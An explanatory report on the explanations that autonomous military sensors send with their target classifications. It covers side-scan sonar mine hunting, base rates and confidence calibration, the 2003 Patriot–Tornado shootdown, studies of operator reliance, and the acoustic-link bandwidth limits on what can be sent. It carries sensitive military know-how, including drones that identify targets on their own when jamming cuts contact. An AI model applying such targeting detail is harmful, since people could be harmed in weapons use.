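# Explanations sent with automated target classifications from autonomous military sensors to human operators

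## What does an autonomous sensor report, and who has to judge it?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in sensor data and classifies them, for example as "mine-like" or "harmless", or as "drone" or "bird". Armed forces use it on sonar, radar and camera data. When a person confirms the result, the US military calls this *aided* target recognition, or AiTR. Previously, that person could see the sensor data. A sonar analyst went through the recordings after a survey, and a soldier watched a drone's video feed. Increasingly, the software runs on the uncrewed vehicle and sends back only its result, over an acoustic, radio or satellite link. The person who receives it, the operator, then has to accept, reject or investigate the classification without having seen the data behind it. An explanation here means anything sent with the label that helps the operator judge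 it.

The problem is greatest under water. A pilot can steer an aerial drone by radio or satellite, but DST Group, Australia's defence science agency, notes that communicating through water is much harder, so underwater vehicles need more autonomy. One of their main military jobs is hunting mines. In *Undersea drones*, Mishra (2026) reports that the war in West Asia revived concern about mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and that India has built small underwater vehicles that use deep learning to classify mine-like objects during a mission.

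Suppose a navy ship is waiting outside a lane that may contain mines. About 20 kilometers away, an autonomous underwater vehicle runs up and down the lane with a side-scan sonar. On its third pass, it passes an object half a meter tall lying on the sand to starboard. Information about the object goes through several steps before it reaches the operator's screen.

### From a pulse of sound to a picture

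A side-scan sonar sends pulses of sound, or pings, out to the side of the vehicle carrying it. According to Dura's review chapter on how software finds mines and other man-made objects in side-scan images, each ping typically spreads about 1 degree horizontally and about 40 degrees vertically, so its echoes come from one thin strip of seabed at right angles to the vehicle's path. The first echo returns from the bottom directly below after 2*h*/*c* seconds, where *h* is the sonar's height above the bottom and *c* is the speed of sound in water, roughly 1,500 meters per second. For a vehicle 10 meters up, the first echo takes about 13 milliseconds, and echoes from farther out arrive later.

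The sonar's processor cuts this stream of echoes into equal slices of time, averages the signal within each slice and writes the average as one gray pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Each ping gives one line of the image, typically with about 1,024 pixels on each side of the vehicle, and the lines build up a picture of the seabed as the vehicle moves forward. The processor also has to amplify the later, weaker echoes and correct for equal slices of time covering unequal stretches of seabed. The image has therefore already been through a good deal of computation before any recognition software analyzes it.

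In that image, the near face of the object on the sand reflects sound strongly and appears as a bright patch called the highlight. The object blocks sound from reaching a strip of seabed behind it, which appears as a dark patch called the acoustic shadow. The shadow is often more informative than the highlight because its length depends on the object's height. If the object is half a meter tall and lies 40 meters to the side of a sonar 10 meters above a flat bottom, similar triangles give a shadow length of 0.5 × 40 / (10 − 0.5), or about 2.1 meters. An analyst can also use this relationship to calculate the object's height from the length of its shadow. Dura notes that shadows also look more consistent than highlights, and that some of the most successful detection algorithms have used the shadow alone.

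According to *SCTD 3.0* (2026), a large dataset of sonar images from real marine surveys, shadows are often faint or missing where the seabed undulates or the object hangs in the water, so recognition methods that rely on them fail. Burial also weakens the object's echo, which leads to missed detections.

### From a picture to a label

The next step is detection, in which the software searches the image for regions that might hold a mine. Dura describes one established method, the matched filter, which slides a template with areas for the highlight and the shadow over the image. The filter scores the fit at every position and flags any score above a threshold, so lowering the threshold flags more mines but also more rocks.

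Classification then assigns each flagged region to a class. Older programs measured features that an engineer had chosen, such as the shape of the shadow, and fed the measurements to a statistical classifier. Newer ones use neural networks that learn their own features from examples, which improves results but makes the basis of any single result harder to state. Writers do not use "detection" and "classification" consistently (Dura remarks that detecting a mine already involves some classifying), but the naval sequence is fairly settled. *Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives it as detection, classification, identification and disposal. In this sequence, classification establishes only that an object is "mine-like". Identification establishes what the object is and requires a closer look, for instance with a camera. Commander Herman Lammers, director of NATO's mine warfare center,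 says in MarineLink's *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges* that buried mines can at best be classified, not identified.

Kwon and colleagues also give an idea of how well current classifiers perform. They trained theirs on a public collection of 1,170 side-scan images containing 668 labeled objects, of which 437 were mine-like and 231 were harmless objects on the seabed. When the classifier only had to separate mine-like objects from everything else, it reached an F1 score of 0.935. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that were right; 1 is perfect.) It recognized about 91 percent of the mine-like objects. When it also had to tell harmless objects from bare seabed, the score fell to 0.820, and it did worst on the harmless objects. These figures probably overstate how well a vehicle would do at sea. The two-class test used only 86 image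 patches from the same collection as the training data, and each patch came from a region that somebody had already marked, whereas a vehicle in an unfamiliar lane has to find the objects first.

Along with the label, a classifier usually produces a confidence score, a number that often runs from 0 to 1. The score looks like a probability, but only testing can show whether it matches how often the classifier is right.

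### What reaches the ship

The vehicle now has a contact, which is a detected object that the sensor reports along with its position. (Midtgaard's *Automated change detection in streaming SAS imagery* uses the word in much the same way, for detected mine-like objects.) In the example, the message might consist of a latitude and longitude, a time, the label "mine-like" and a score of 0.87.

Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs* puts the typical rate of an acoustic link over tens of kilometers at a few hundred bits per second. It explains that such links can carry an underwater vehicle's status, position and interpreted results such as detections, while the sonar imagery normally stays in the vehicle's memory until recovery. Engineers have long wanted to send a little more than the result alone. Marine Technology Magazine (2011), describing a planned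 mine-hunting system called Ocean Shield, reported that the crewed side needed to know in real time that the vehicle had detected a mine-like object, where it was, and its "possible specific identifying features", which are in effect an explanation of the detection.

The operator can respond to the message in four ways. Accepting it marks a probable mine on the chart, for ships to avoid and someone to deal with later. Rejecting it marks the spot as clear. The third option is to ask for more information, either further data about the contact or another pass from a different direction. The object may well look different from there, because the strength of its echo depends on the angle at which the sound hits it. The fourth is to send a second vehicle to identify the object and, if it is a mine, destroy it.

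Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances have very different consequences. A wrong rejection can leave a live mine in a lane that ships believe is safe. A wrong acceptance uses vehicle time on a rock, which becomes a problem when there are hundreds of rocks. Lammers observes that the more objects a search detects, the more time proper classification needs. The operator may also have a smaller role than "judge" suggests. Hydro International describes a vehicle that interprets its own data and acts on the result, with a human supervisor who can veto it. Under that arrangement, if nobody has time to examine a contact, the vehicle acts on the classifier's label alone.

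A commercial system from late 2026 is close to the example, except that its vehicle surfaces to send its results. Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026) reports, from the company's own announcement, that Bedrock, a US survey company, runs ATR on board its underwater vehicles at the end of each survey line, usually in under a minute. The vehicle then surfaces and sends each contact ashore with its sonar image. Experts compare the image with and without the model's interpretation and accept, reject or annotate the contact. Bridgit Boulahanis, who heads the company's data work, argues that "a list of coordinates from an algorithm isn't a true contact". Surfacing makes the image available, but a vehicle hunting mines far from its ship, or trying to stay hidden, may not be free to surface.

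### Three things an explanation can contain

The image that Bedrock's experts receive is sensor evidence, meaning data from the sensor itself that the operator can interpret independently. For the object on the sand, this evidence could be a snippet (a small image cut out around the contact) or just a few measurements, such as a shadow length of 2.1 meters.

The classifier's reasons describe what drove the label. They might take the form of a heat map, which is an overlay marking the pixels that most affected the classification, or a short text stating, for example, that the outline of the shadow counted most. Classifiers do not provide such reasons automatically. According to the abstract of *Mine detection and classification in side scan sonar*, a journal article on automated mine hunting, trained models often give a "black box" answer, so that even when the result is correct, it is very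 difficult to determine why the model produced it.

Reliability information describes how often the system has been right in given conditions. For example, the operator might learn that in trials over flat sand, 80 of every 100 contacts labelled "mine-like" were labelled correctly, but over rock only 30 were (the numbers are invented). Conditions matter because, according to the same abstract, a trained model's success often depends on how closely the new data resemble the training data.

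These are easy to confuse, but an operator can have any one of them without the others. For example, an operator who sees a crisp, mine-shaped shadow in a snippet may agree with the label without knowing that the classifier responded mainly to ripples in the surrounding sand, which would be a good reason to distrust its later labels. A heat map could reveal this, provided that it accurately describes how the classifier works. A record of 80 correct labels in 100 helps the operator decide how much checking to do overall, but not whether this particular label is wrong. The confidence score of 0.87 is easily mistaken for such a record, but the classifier computes it from a single image, and it need not reflect how often past labels were correct.

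### What operators are shown in 2026

Outside mine hunting, military automatic target recognition (ATR) in 2026 consists of trials, procurement requests and new products. Public accounts of these systems focus on speed and include much less detail about what appears on the operator's screen.

The US Army has been putting aided target recognition on small drones. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes a trial in which a drone took off, searched an area and sent back the targets it detected without further human input. The targets appeared on the map software that soldiers already carry on a handheld device, and a squad leader who took part liked the prospect of choosing which to nominate for attack. The Army had not fielded the system then. ExecutiveGov reports that by October 2026 its developers had tested the technology with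 an operational unit and were planning a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Neither account mentions confidence scores, reasons or error rates on the soldier's display.

The same information is missing for the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that an AI model had, for the first time in flight, generated an independent combat identification on the pilot's display by resolving ambiguities among emitters (sources of radio or radar signals). The pilot usually cannot check such an identification by eye, because modern air combat mostly takes place beyond visual range, according to Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026). The article adds that good training data are scarce because unfriendly nations hide what their aircraft can do. During the test, engineers labeled new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and reloaded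 it for the next flight. Such quick updates are an advantage against a changing enemy, but reliability information gathered on one version of the model only partly applies to the next.

In the Pentagon's counter-drone request, the operator is much closer to the sensor. The Defense Innovation Unit's *CUAS Close-In Kinetic Defeat Enhancement*, with responses due by 15 May 2026, sought aided target recognition for remotely operated gun turrets on vehicles. The software should help the operator tell threats from non-threats, which Military Times describes as telling drones from birds and other things. The request requires a human in the loop and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI, and it calls for less "cognitive burden" on the operator. It does not call for reasons or a confidence score. The operator may have little time for either, since a drone flying straight at the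 turret at 30 meters per second covers the distance from the desired detection range of 600 meters to the minimum engagement range of 100 meters in about 17 seconds. The turret does have its own video, so the operator has some sensor evidence without anyone sending it.

Clarity, which the German company Helsing launched on 11 November 2026, is the only one of the four systems whose maker advertises explanations. It is software, not a sensor, and combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and written reports to find military targets. CNA's *Helsing enters market for battlefield software built on combat data* reports that it assigns confidence levels and recommends responses while showing users the underlying evidence. Human operators approve every target and every handover to a weapon, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Helsing launches European alternative to Palantir's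 military AI*. All of these claims come from Helsing, which has not disclosed whether any armed force uses the software. Playtech's *Un sistem AI european promite să identifice ținte militare în câteva secunde* notes that the launch came with no independent assessment of accuracy in combat.

Clarity also filters what the operator sees. News.at's *Helsing gegen Palantir* reports that the software proposes a target only when several independent sources agree and confidence is high, and that it logs each decision with the name of the person responsible. The filter should spare operators many weak proposals. But because nearly every proposal they see has a high score and apparent agreement between sources, those two signals can do little to help them identify the wrong ones.

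## Why is a label with a confidence score not enough?

Suppose the vehicle surveying the lane reports 1,000 contacts, of which 20 are mines. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Its fairly good classifier labels 90 percent of the mines "mine-like" and gives the same label to only 10 percent of the other contacts. The operator therefore receives 18 correct flags, along with 98 false ones for rocks and pieces of scrap among the other 980 contacts. Of the 116 flagged contacts, about 15.5 percent are mines.

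This may seem too low, because the classifier is right about 900 of the 1,000 contacts. The explanation is the base rate, which is the share of contacts that really are targets before any classifier has examined them. Here it is 2 percent. Harmless objects outnumber mines 49 to 1, so a small error rate on harmless objects produces far more flags than a high success rate on mines. (A program that labeled every contact harmless would be right 98 percent of the time and find nothing.)

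Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse. The classifier is nine times as likely to flag a mine as another object (0.9 / 0.1), so a flag multiplies the odds of a mine by nine. The odds start at 20 to 980 and end at 180 to 980, which is 18 to 98. In a lane where 200 of the 1,000 contacts were mines, its flags would be right 69 percent of the time. In a lane with only two mines, they would be right less than 2 percent of the time. The operator could see the same message in all three lanes.

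A contact with a 15.5 percent chance of being a mine can still be worth inspecting. If overlooking a mine is 20 times as bad as inspecting a rock, inspection is worthwhile whenever 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of a mine, so any *p* above about 5 percent is enough. The flagged contacts are well above that threshold, and the unflagged ones (2 mines among 884) are well below it. The operator should therefore inspect every flagged contact and expect most of them to be harmless. This is hard to keep doing without knowing the base rate. Even when the classifier is working as designed, there is about a one-in-six chance that the first ten flagged contacts will all be harmless, and an operator who does not expect this may start rejecting its flags.

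### When does 0.87 mean 87 percent?

The object on the sand, which scored 0.87, has an 87 percent chance of being a mine only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 87 percent of all contacts with that score are mines. Testers check this by grouping contacts with similar scores and counting the mines in each group. If 100 test contacts score between 0.85 and 0.90 and only 60 are mines, the classifier is overconfident in that range, and its makers can correct the scores. A classifier can rank contacts well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving all of a calibrated classifier's scores would make them too low but leave the ranking unchanged.

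Calibration also depends on which contacts the testers used. In the collection that Kwon and colleagues used, about 65 percent of the labeled objects were mine-like. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on objects in that proportion, a score of 0.87 corresponds to odds of 6.7 to 1 that an object is a mine. A factor of 1.9 in those odds comes from mines outnumbering harmless objects in the collection, so the image itself contributes a factor of only about 3.5. In the lane, where the odds start at 20 to 980, the same image gives about a 7 percent chance that the object is a mine.

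That correction is easy for anyone who knows both base rates. It assumes, however, that mines and harmless objects look the same in the lane as they did in the test data, which often isn't true:

- **Seabed.** A rocky bottom has more objects whose highlights and shadows resemble those of a mine, so more of the contacts that score 0.87 are rocks.
- **Sensor angle.** If the object on the sand lay twice as far to the side of the sonar, its shadow would be 4.2 meters long instead of 2.1. If the training images came mostly from short distances, the classifier has had little practice with the longer shadow.
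- **Target set.** Many neural networks divide a total score of 1 among the classes they learned in training. A new type of mine has no class of its own, so its score has to go to the existing ones, and "harmless" may receive most of it.

No simple formula corrects for these changes. Engineers need labeled examples from the new conditions, and a navy usually has few of them before it has cleared the lane. Meanwhile, the scores can stay as high as before, so the operator gets no warning from them.

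### Different evidence can produce the same score

Even a well-calibrated score doesn't show why it is high or low. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, lists four difficulties in identifying a target from several sources. The evidence may be imprecise, it may belong to a different object nearby, the sources may disagree, or the target's true identity may not be among the possibilities considered.

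The transferable belief model is a mathematical way of distinguishing some of these. It allows evidence to support a group of possibilities without dividing that support among them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 45 percent of the evidence on one sonar contact supports "mine", 45 percent supports "rock" and 10 percent fits either. For a second contact, the figures are 5, 5 and 90 percent. To get a single probability, the model splits the undecided part equally, so both contacts get a 0.5 probability of being a mine. But the first has strong evidence on both sides, so the operator needs to find out which part is misleading, while the second has almost no evidence either way, and another pass with the sonar might settle it. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* therefore recommends that automated systems convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the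 person using them.

A confidence score also doesn't show what the classifier based its label on. In 2003, a missile crew in Kuwait had to act on a label without knowing how weak the evidence for it was.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Both crew members died. Patriot is a ground-based air and missile defense system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the British inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly at them. An electronic query asking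 the object to identify itself as friendly got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense.

The computer had classified the object by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification query, with preset criteria. These criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The crew's own query may have looked like an independent check on the label, but the label already depended partly on the lack of a reply.

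The inquiry concluded that the Tornado did not respond because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's equipment for querying the encrypted code was working, but it did not have the settings for a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used and that might also have helped.

The crew also knew little about the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The inquiry thought that more information about the airspace would have made them more likely to recognize the aircraft as friendly. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust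 the system, and had given them little practice in recognizing false alarms.

A single line could have listed the basis for the label: a flight path matching a generic missile profile, no reply to the encrypted query, and no check of the simpler code. It is uncertain whether this would have saved the Tornado. The crew would have had to read the line within the minute and go against their training. The Ministry of Defence also lists the rules of engagement, aircraft routing and several other causes.

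Missiles were also very rare compared with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, a system that recognized every missile but mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would raise a false alarm half of the times it raised an alarm. Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents during the war, killing three people. The board noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and recommended giving operators more control.

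Operators can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct classification. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result under extreme stress. Telling operators to trust the system less might have helped the Patriot crew, but it would have made the *Vincennes* crew's error more likely.

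### What happens when operators know how reliable the aid is?

If a confidence score can't be taken at face value, one remedy is to tell operators how often the system is right. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this with a combat identification aid for soldiers. Bryant (2009) summarizes their work for Canada's defense research agency in *Combat Identification (15au)*. The real device is a rifle-mounted laser that queries a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. A reply identifies a friend, but no reply could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder, the same problem the Patriot crew faced.

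The researchers measured how often participants shot enemies (hits) and how often they shot friends (false alarms). From these rates they calculated sensitivity, which is how well a person tells the two groups apart, and response bias, which is how readily the person shoots. The best response bias depends on how common enemies are and how serious each kind of error is, much as the decision to inspect a contact does in the mine example. The researchers set both factors, so they could calculate the ideal bias for each aid and see whether a participant relied on the aid too much or too little.

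Participants were poor at estimating the aid's reliability from experience, and their beliefs often didn't match its real accuracy. These beliefs mattered because participants trusted the aid more when they thought it was reliable, and relied on it more when they trusted it. When the researchers told them its true reliability, both trust and reliance became more appropriate. A later experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared ways of displaying this information. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined its answer and its reliability than when the two appeared separately. They also told friends from enemies better when the display used a symbol that visibly degraded as reliability fell. Bryant concludes that such systems should include information about the reliability of their outputs.

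A smaller experiment used target recognition software and experienced analysts. Setter, Marciano and colleagues, in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, a 2007 conference paper, tested 12 Israeli Air Force experts in interpreting radar images. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some of them targets, and the analysts marked the ones they believed were targets. In half of the blocks of images, red rectangles showed which objects an ATR system had selected. The researchers told the analysts what share of the selected objects really were targets: 80, 50 or 33 percent. This is the same measure as the 15.5 percent in the mine example. The results were:

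| Share of the aid's selections that were targets | Targets found without aid | Targets found with aid | Other objects marked without aid | Other objects marked with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 71% | 18% | 27% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 24% | 23% |
| 33% | 66% | 52% | 26% | 21% |

With the 80 percent aid, analysts found more targets but also wrongly marked more harmless objects. With the 33 percent aid they did less of both, and found fewer targets than they had without any aid. Reliability had no significant effect on how much the aid changed their ability to tell targets from other objects. Setter and colleagues conclude that it mainly changed how willing the analysts were to mark something. However, with only 12 analysts, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. The extra false marks with the 80 percent aid are consistent with over-reliance, but they do not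 prove that analysts were accepting the aid's mistakes, because the figures combine objects the aid had wrongly selected with objects it had left alone.

The bottom row is worrying for mine hunting. An operator who learns that only 15.5 percent of flags are right may become stricter, just as the analysts did at 33 percent. That would be dangerous in the lane, where a missed mine does far more harm than a wasted inspection. A reliability figure probably needs to come with guidance, such as "inspect every flagged contact". Setter and colleagues suggest that a separate confidence level for each object would help more, but they did not test this.

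Warning people about a flaw does not always help them work around it. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) gave 24 participants in a simulated shooting task a handheld display showing where friendly soldiers were. The display worked well when it was up to date, but when it was delayed by 10 seconds, participants shot significantly more friends, whether or not they knew about the delay. To use the warning, they would have had to work out where each friend had moved in those 10 seconds, and the display did not help them do that. Similarly, a mine hunter who knows that a classifier does badly over rock needs to know whether a particular contact lies on rock.

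Descriptions without numbers seem to influence people as well. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by their wings and tails, with 7 or 10 seconds to view each one. Most then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. They were most likely to change it when the suggestion came from an extensively tested AI. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong suggestions at random, so the description did not indicate which suggestions were correct.

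The cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent for 702 young members of the public in an earlier version of the experiment. Kahn and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, and suggest that training may be the reason. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to change their answers. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52 percent, which is close to guessing.

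### Facts about the target or advice on what to do?

Reliability information tells the operator how much weight to give the aid's answer. Another option is to change what the aid reports. *Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) describes a simulated air-defense task in which some participants received status information about an aircraft and others received a recommendation on what to do about it. Both kinds of help were useful when the aid was right, but the recommendation did more harm when the aid was wrong. A likely reason is that people who receive only the status still have to decide what to do, and may notice a problem as they do so.

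For the mine hunter, the label "mine-like" works much like a recommendation, because the main decision left is whether to accept it. A shadow length of 2.1 meters, or a note that the contact lies on rock, is closer to status information and takes very little room in a message. Such facts can still mislead an operator who does not know what else could explain them, as happened when the Patriot crew's query received no reply.

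## Which processing steps can the operator not see, and how much can a link carry?

When the vehicle sends the label "mine-like" to the ship, it holds far more data about the object than the message contains. Some of that data would help the operator, but no one would be able to interpret the rest.

### What each step leaves behind

The operator cannot see the raw echoes, because the sonar's processor averages them into pixels. The pixels stay on the vehicle because there are too many to send. *Transmission of images by unmanned underwater vehicles* (Danckaers and Seto, 2019) puts half an hour of side-scan imagery at about 80 megabytes. Sending it would take 33 hours at 5,388 bits per second, the top speed of one widely used acoustic modem.

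Regions that score below the detector's threshold do not appear in the report. Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22*, describe NATO trials off Portugal in which a mine-hunting vehicle analyzed its own sonar images. The established detector found 28 percent of the targets, so an operator relying on it would have seen no sign of the other 72 percent. When the researchers later ran eight neural networks over the full images, the networks gave 56 percent of the targets a score above 0.5. The vehicle's processor could not run all eight during the mission while also forming the sonar images. The paper gives no false-alarm rates for this comparison, so the networks may have found more targets only because they flagged more of everything.

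The report usually omits the threshold as well. If somebody raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 halfway along the lane, the number of contacts falls, and the operator can't tell whether the seabed has fewer suspicious objects or the software is reporting fewer of them. Filters cause the same problem. In the Portuguese trials, one network also estimated the quality of the sonar image. Removing contacts found in poor images cut false alarms by about 20 percent but also slightly reduced correct classifications. That is probably a good trade, but the operator may then mistake a stretch of poor images for clean seabed.

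The classifier also computes scores for the lower-ranked classes. The network in the Portuguese trials produced an overall score and separate scores for a cylinder, a truncated cone, a wedge and a miscellaneous object. If "cylinder" gets 0.48 and "miscellaneous" gets 0.45 (invented numbers), a message that contains only the top class hides a near tie. The network classified the shape correctly for 64 percent of Manta mine targets and 48 percent of Rockan mine targets. It was accurate when the estimated image quality was high, so including the quality estimate makes a reported shape much more useful.

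A neural network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called internal features, between the image and these scores. Nobody designed any of them to stand for "shadow" or "ripple", and a list of them would not help an operator. Kaeli (2017) describes a simple version of this problem in *Do AUVs Dream of Electric Eels?*. Software that sorted seabed photographs by appearance could label them only "Class 1" or "Class 2", and a person had to look at examples to see that one group was rocky and another sandy. Kaeli proposes sending the operator a few representative images early in the mission. In one example, an algorithm chose five images to summarize 2,800. Once the operator has named the groups, the vehicle needs to send only a group number and a position for each later image, and the results form a map. A mine hunter could use the map to learn that a contact lies on rock, but not why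 the classifier labeled it a mine.

### Unreadable, unsent, or late

A person could read rejected detections, lower-scoring classes and thresholds if the vehicle included them in its message. A network's internal features are unreadable at any bandwidth until they are translated into a form such as a heat map, and that translation may be wrong.

The sonar image is readable too, but it often arrives late and can arrive altered. In a test tank, Danckaers and Seto found zeros or random numbers at the ends of some packets (the blocks in which a modem sends data). Their system assembled each image from numbered tiles in a shared library, so they made it show a black tile wherever a number was too high to be in the library. The operator can see that a black tile is missing data, but a random number that matched a real tile would still put an ordinary-looking piece of seabed into the image.

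After the mission, engineers can recover most of the information the operator lacked from the vehicle's storage. It holds the full sonar images and, if engineers chose to record them, the scores, thresholds and rejected detections. Engineers can also recompute the internal features by running the same software on the same images, if the log identifies the software version. The 56 percent result came from this kind of analysis. Engineers can use the logs to find missed mines, provide reliability information for later missions and help explain an accident.

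Data stored on the vehicle until recovery rarely help with the decision at hand. Danckaers and Seto note that recovering a vehicle, downloading its data and relaunching it can take a long time, depending on the sea and the size of the area. Meanwhile, the vehicle can't continue its survey or revisit a contact, and nobody can direct another vehicle to a contact whose position is still stored on board. In the running example, a vehicle moving at 2 meters per second would need almost three hours just to cover the 20 kilometers back to the ship. Schneider (2013), in *Advances in Integrating Autonomy with Acoustic Communications for Intelligent Networks*, calls missions to detect mines or submarines useless without timely reports.

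### How long does one snippet take?

The Micro-Modem, from the US research center Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, is an acoustic modem used on underwater vehicles, surface vessels and seabed sensors. The institution's *Micromodem-2 User's Guide* (2026) gives rates from 80 to 5,388 bits per second and recommends 498, 1,301 and 5,388 for most purposes. Its *Micro-Modem Software Interface Guide* (2013) gives the same rates, though classifiers have improved greatly since then.

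Danckaers and Seto's software cut out snippets of 80 by 140 pixels, enough to show the target and some of the seabed around it. At 8 bits per pixel, each uncompressed snippet is 89,600 bits. The table gives the time to send one uncompressed snippet, the snippets of all 116 flagged contacts in the earlier example, and one 32-byte (256-bit) report.

| Bits per second | One snippet | 116 snippets | One 32-byte report |
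|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 19 minutes | 36 hours | 3.2 seconds |
| 498 | 3 minutes | 5.8 hours | 0.5 seconds |
| 1,301 | 69 seconds | 2.2 hours | 0.2 seconds |
| 5,388 | 17 seconds | 32 minutes | 0.05 seconds |

A snippet takes 350 times as long as a report. Compression narrows the gap considerably, with some loss of detail.

These times leave out losses and overhead, which can be large. In an example from a 2013 Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution guide, one packet takes 7.5 seconds in a network 2.25 kilometers across: 3.5 seconds for the data, 3 for the sound to travel there and back, and 1 for the acknowledgment. At the slowest rate, a packet holds 32 bytes, so a snippet needs 350 packets. If the vehicle waits for each acknowledgment, sending the snippet takes 44 minutes instead of 19. The vehicle's navigation signals may also need time on the same channel.

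The same exchange would take much longer over 20 kilometers. Sound takes about 13 seconds to travel that far, so each packet would take 31 seconds and each snippet three hours. The vehicle could carry the image home in about the same time. A real link of that length would also need lower frequencies or a chain of relays, because sound at the modem's usual frequency, around 25 kilohertz, fades long before 20 kilometers. Few engineers would send an image this way, but even a single question from the operator and its answer would take almost half a minute to travel through the water.

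### Lost packets and jammed links

The fastest rate is often the least reliable. Danckaers and Seto sent sonar snippets at 498 and 1,301 bits per second between modems up to 200 meters apart in a Canadian harbor basin, and found the slower rate more reliable at the longer distances. Most packets arrived at distances under 130 meters and most failed beyond that, which matched the range Danckaers and Seto expected from the speed of sound at different depths that day. In a later exercise in Scotland, on a day with more wind and waves, packets occasionally went missing at distances under 150 meters.

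A long message is less likely to arrive complete. If one packet in ten is lost, independently of the others, a short report in one packet has a 90 percent chance of arriving. A snippet sent at 1,301 bits per second needs 22 packets, and the chance that all of them arrive is 0.9²², or about 10 percent. An incomplete image may still be useful, but it may lack the half with the shadow.

The Micro-Modem does not resend lost packets by itself, so the vehicle's software has to decide whether to try again. Some systems don't ask for acknowledgments. In *Advantages of Automatic Target Recognition Multi-Vehicle Synergy in Underwater Environments*, Liss, Nguyen and Mattern describe software from their company, SeeByte, in which each vehicle broadcasts in a fixed time slot without waiting for a reply. Other vehicles can pass its messages on to the operator. Not waiting avoids delays, but an empty screen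 can then mean either that the vehicle found nothing or that its report was lost. Numbering the contacts would help, because an operator who receives contacts 41 and 43 knows to ask for 42.

Messages can also be lost before the modem sends them. According to Schneider, underwater vehicles usually have more data than their links will ever carry. His software chooses the next message by its importance, its urgency and the time since the last message of its type, and it gives messages a time limit. If the explanation travels separately and at a lower priority, the label may get through while the explanation expires in the queue. Putting both in one message avoids this.

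Radio links carry much more data, but an enemy can block them completely. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a 2026 report from Ukraine, describes Russian jamming of satellite navigation, control channels and data links. When a drone loses contact, software can take over some of the operator's functions, including finding the target again. In one arrangement, the operator guides the drone to the target area. If contact then fails, the drone searches for and identifies the target by itself.

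No explanation of that identification, however short, can reach the operator before the drone attacks, so the operator has to decide earlier, using reliability information. Irina Terekh, head of the Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point, told UNN that a human should make the final decision. If the link is jammed, the operator may make that decision well before the software picks out a particular vehicle.

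### What do message formats have room for?

Even when a link works, the operator receives only what the message format can hold. *A Compact Control Language for AUV acoustic communication* (Stokey, Freitag and Grund, 2005) introduced a set of standard messages for underwater vehicles, almost all under 32 bytes, covering commands and data from typical sensors. According to Schneider, these messages are fixed in the software and mostly use whole bytes, so a value that needs 11 bits takes up 16.

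Schneider's alternative, the Dynamic Compact Control Language (DCCL), lets users define their own messages. They declare each field's minimum, maximum and number of decimal places, *d*. A required number takes log₂((max − min) × 10^*d* + 1) bits, rounded up, so a whole number from 0 to 5,000 needs 13 bits instead of the 32 that computers often use. In one of Schneider's examples, ten readings each of depth, temperature and salinity fit into 35 bytes, compared with 81 in a common general-purpose format.

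With these rules, a short explanation takes very little room. The following layout for a mine-hunting report is invented, but the sizes follow Schneider's method:

| Field | Range | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Message type | up to 128 types | 8 |
| Contact number | 0 to 999 | 10 |
| Time of day | to the second | 17 |
| Position | to the meter, in a 30-kilometer square | 30 |
| Label | 4 classes | 2 |
| Confidence score | 0.00 to 1.00 | 7 |
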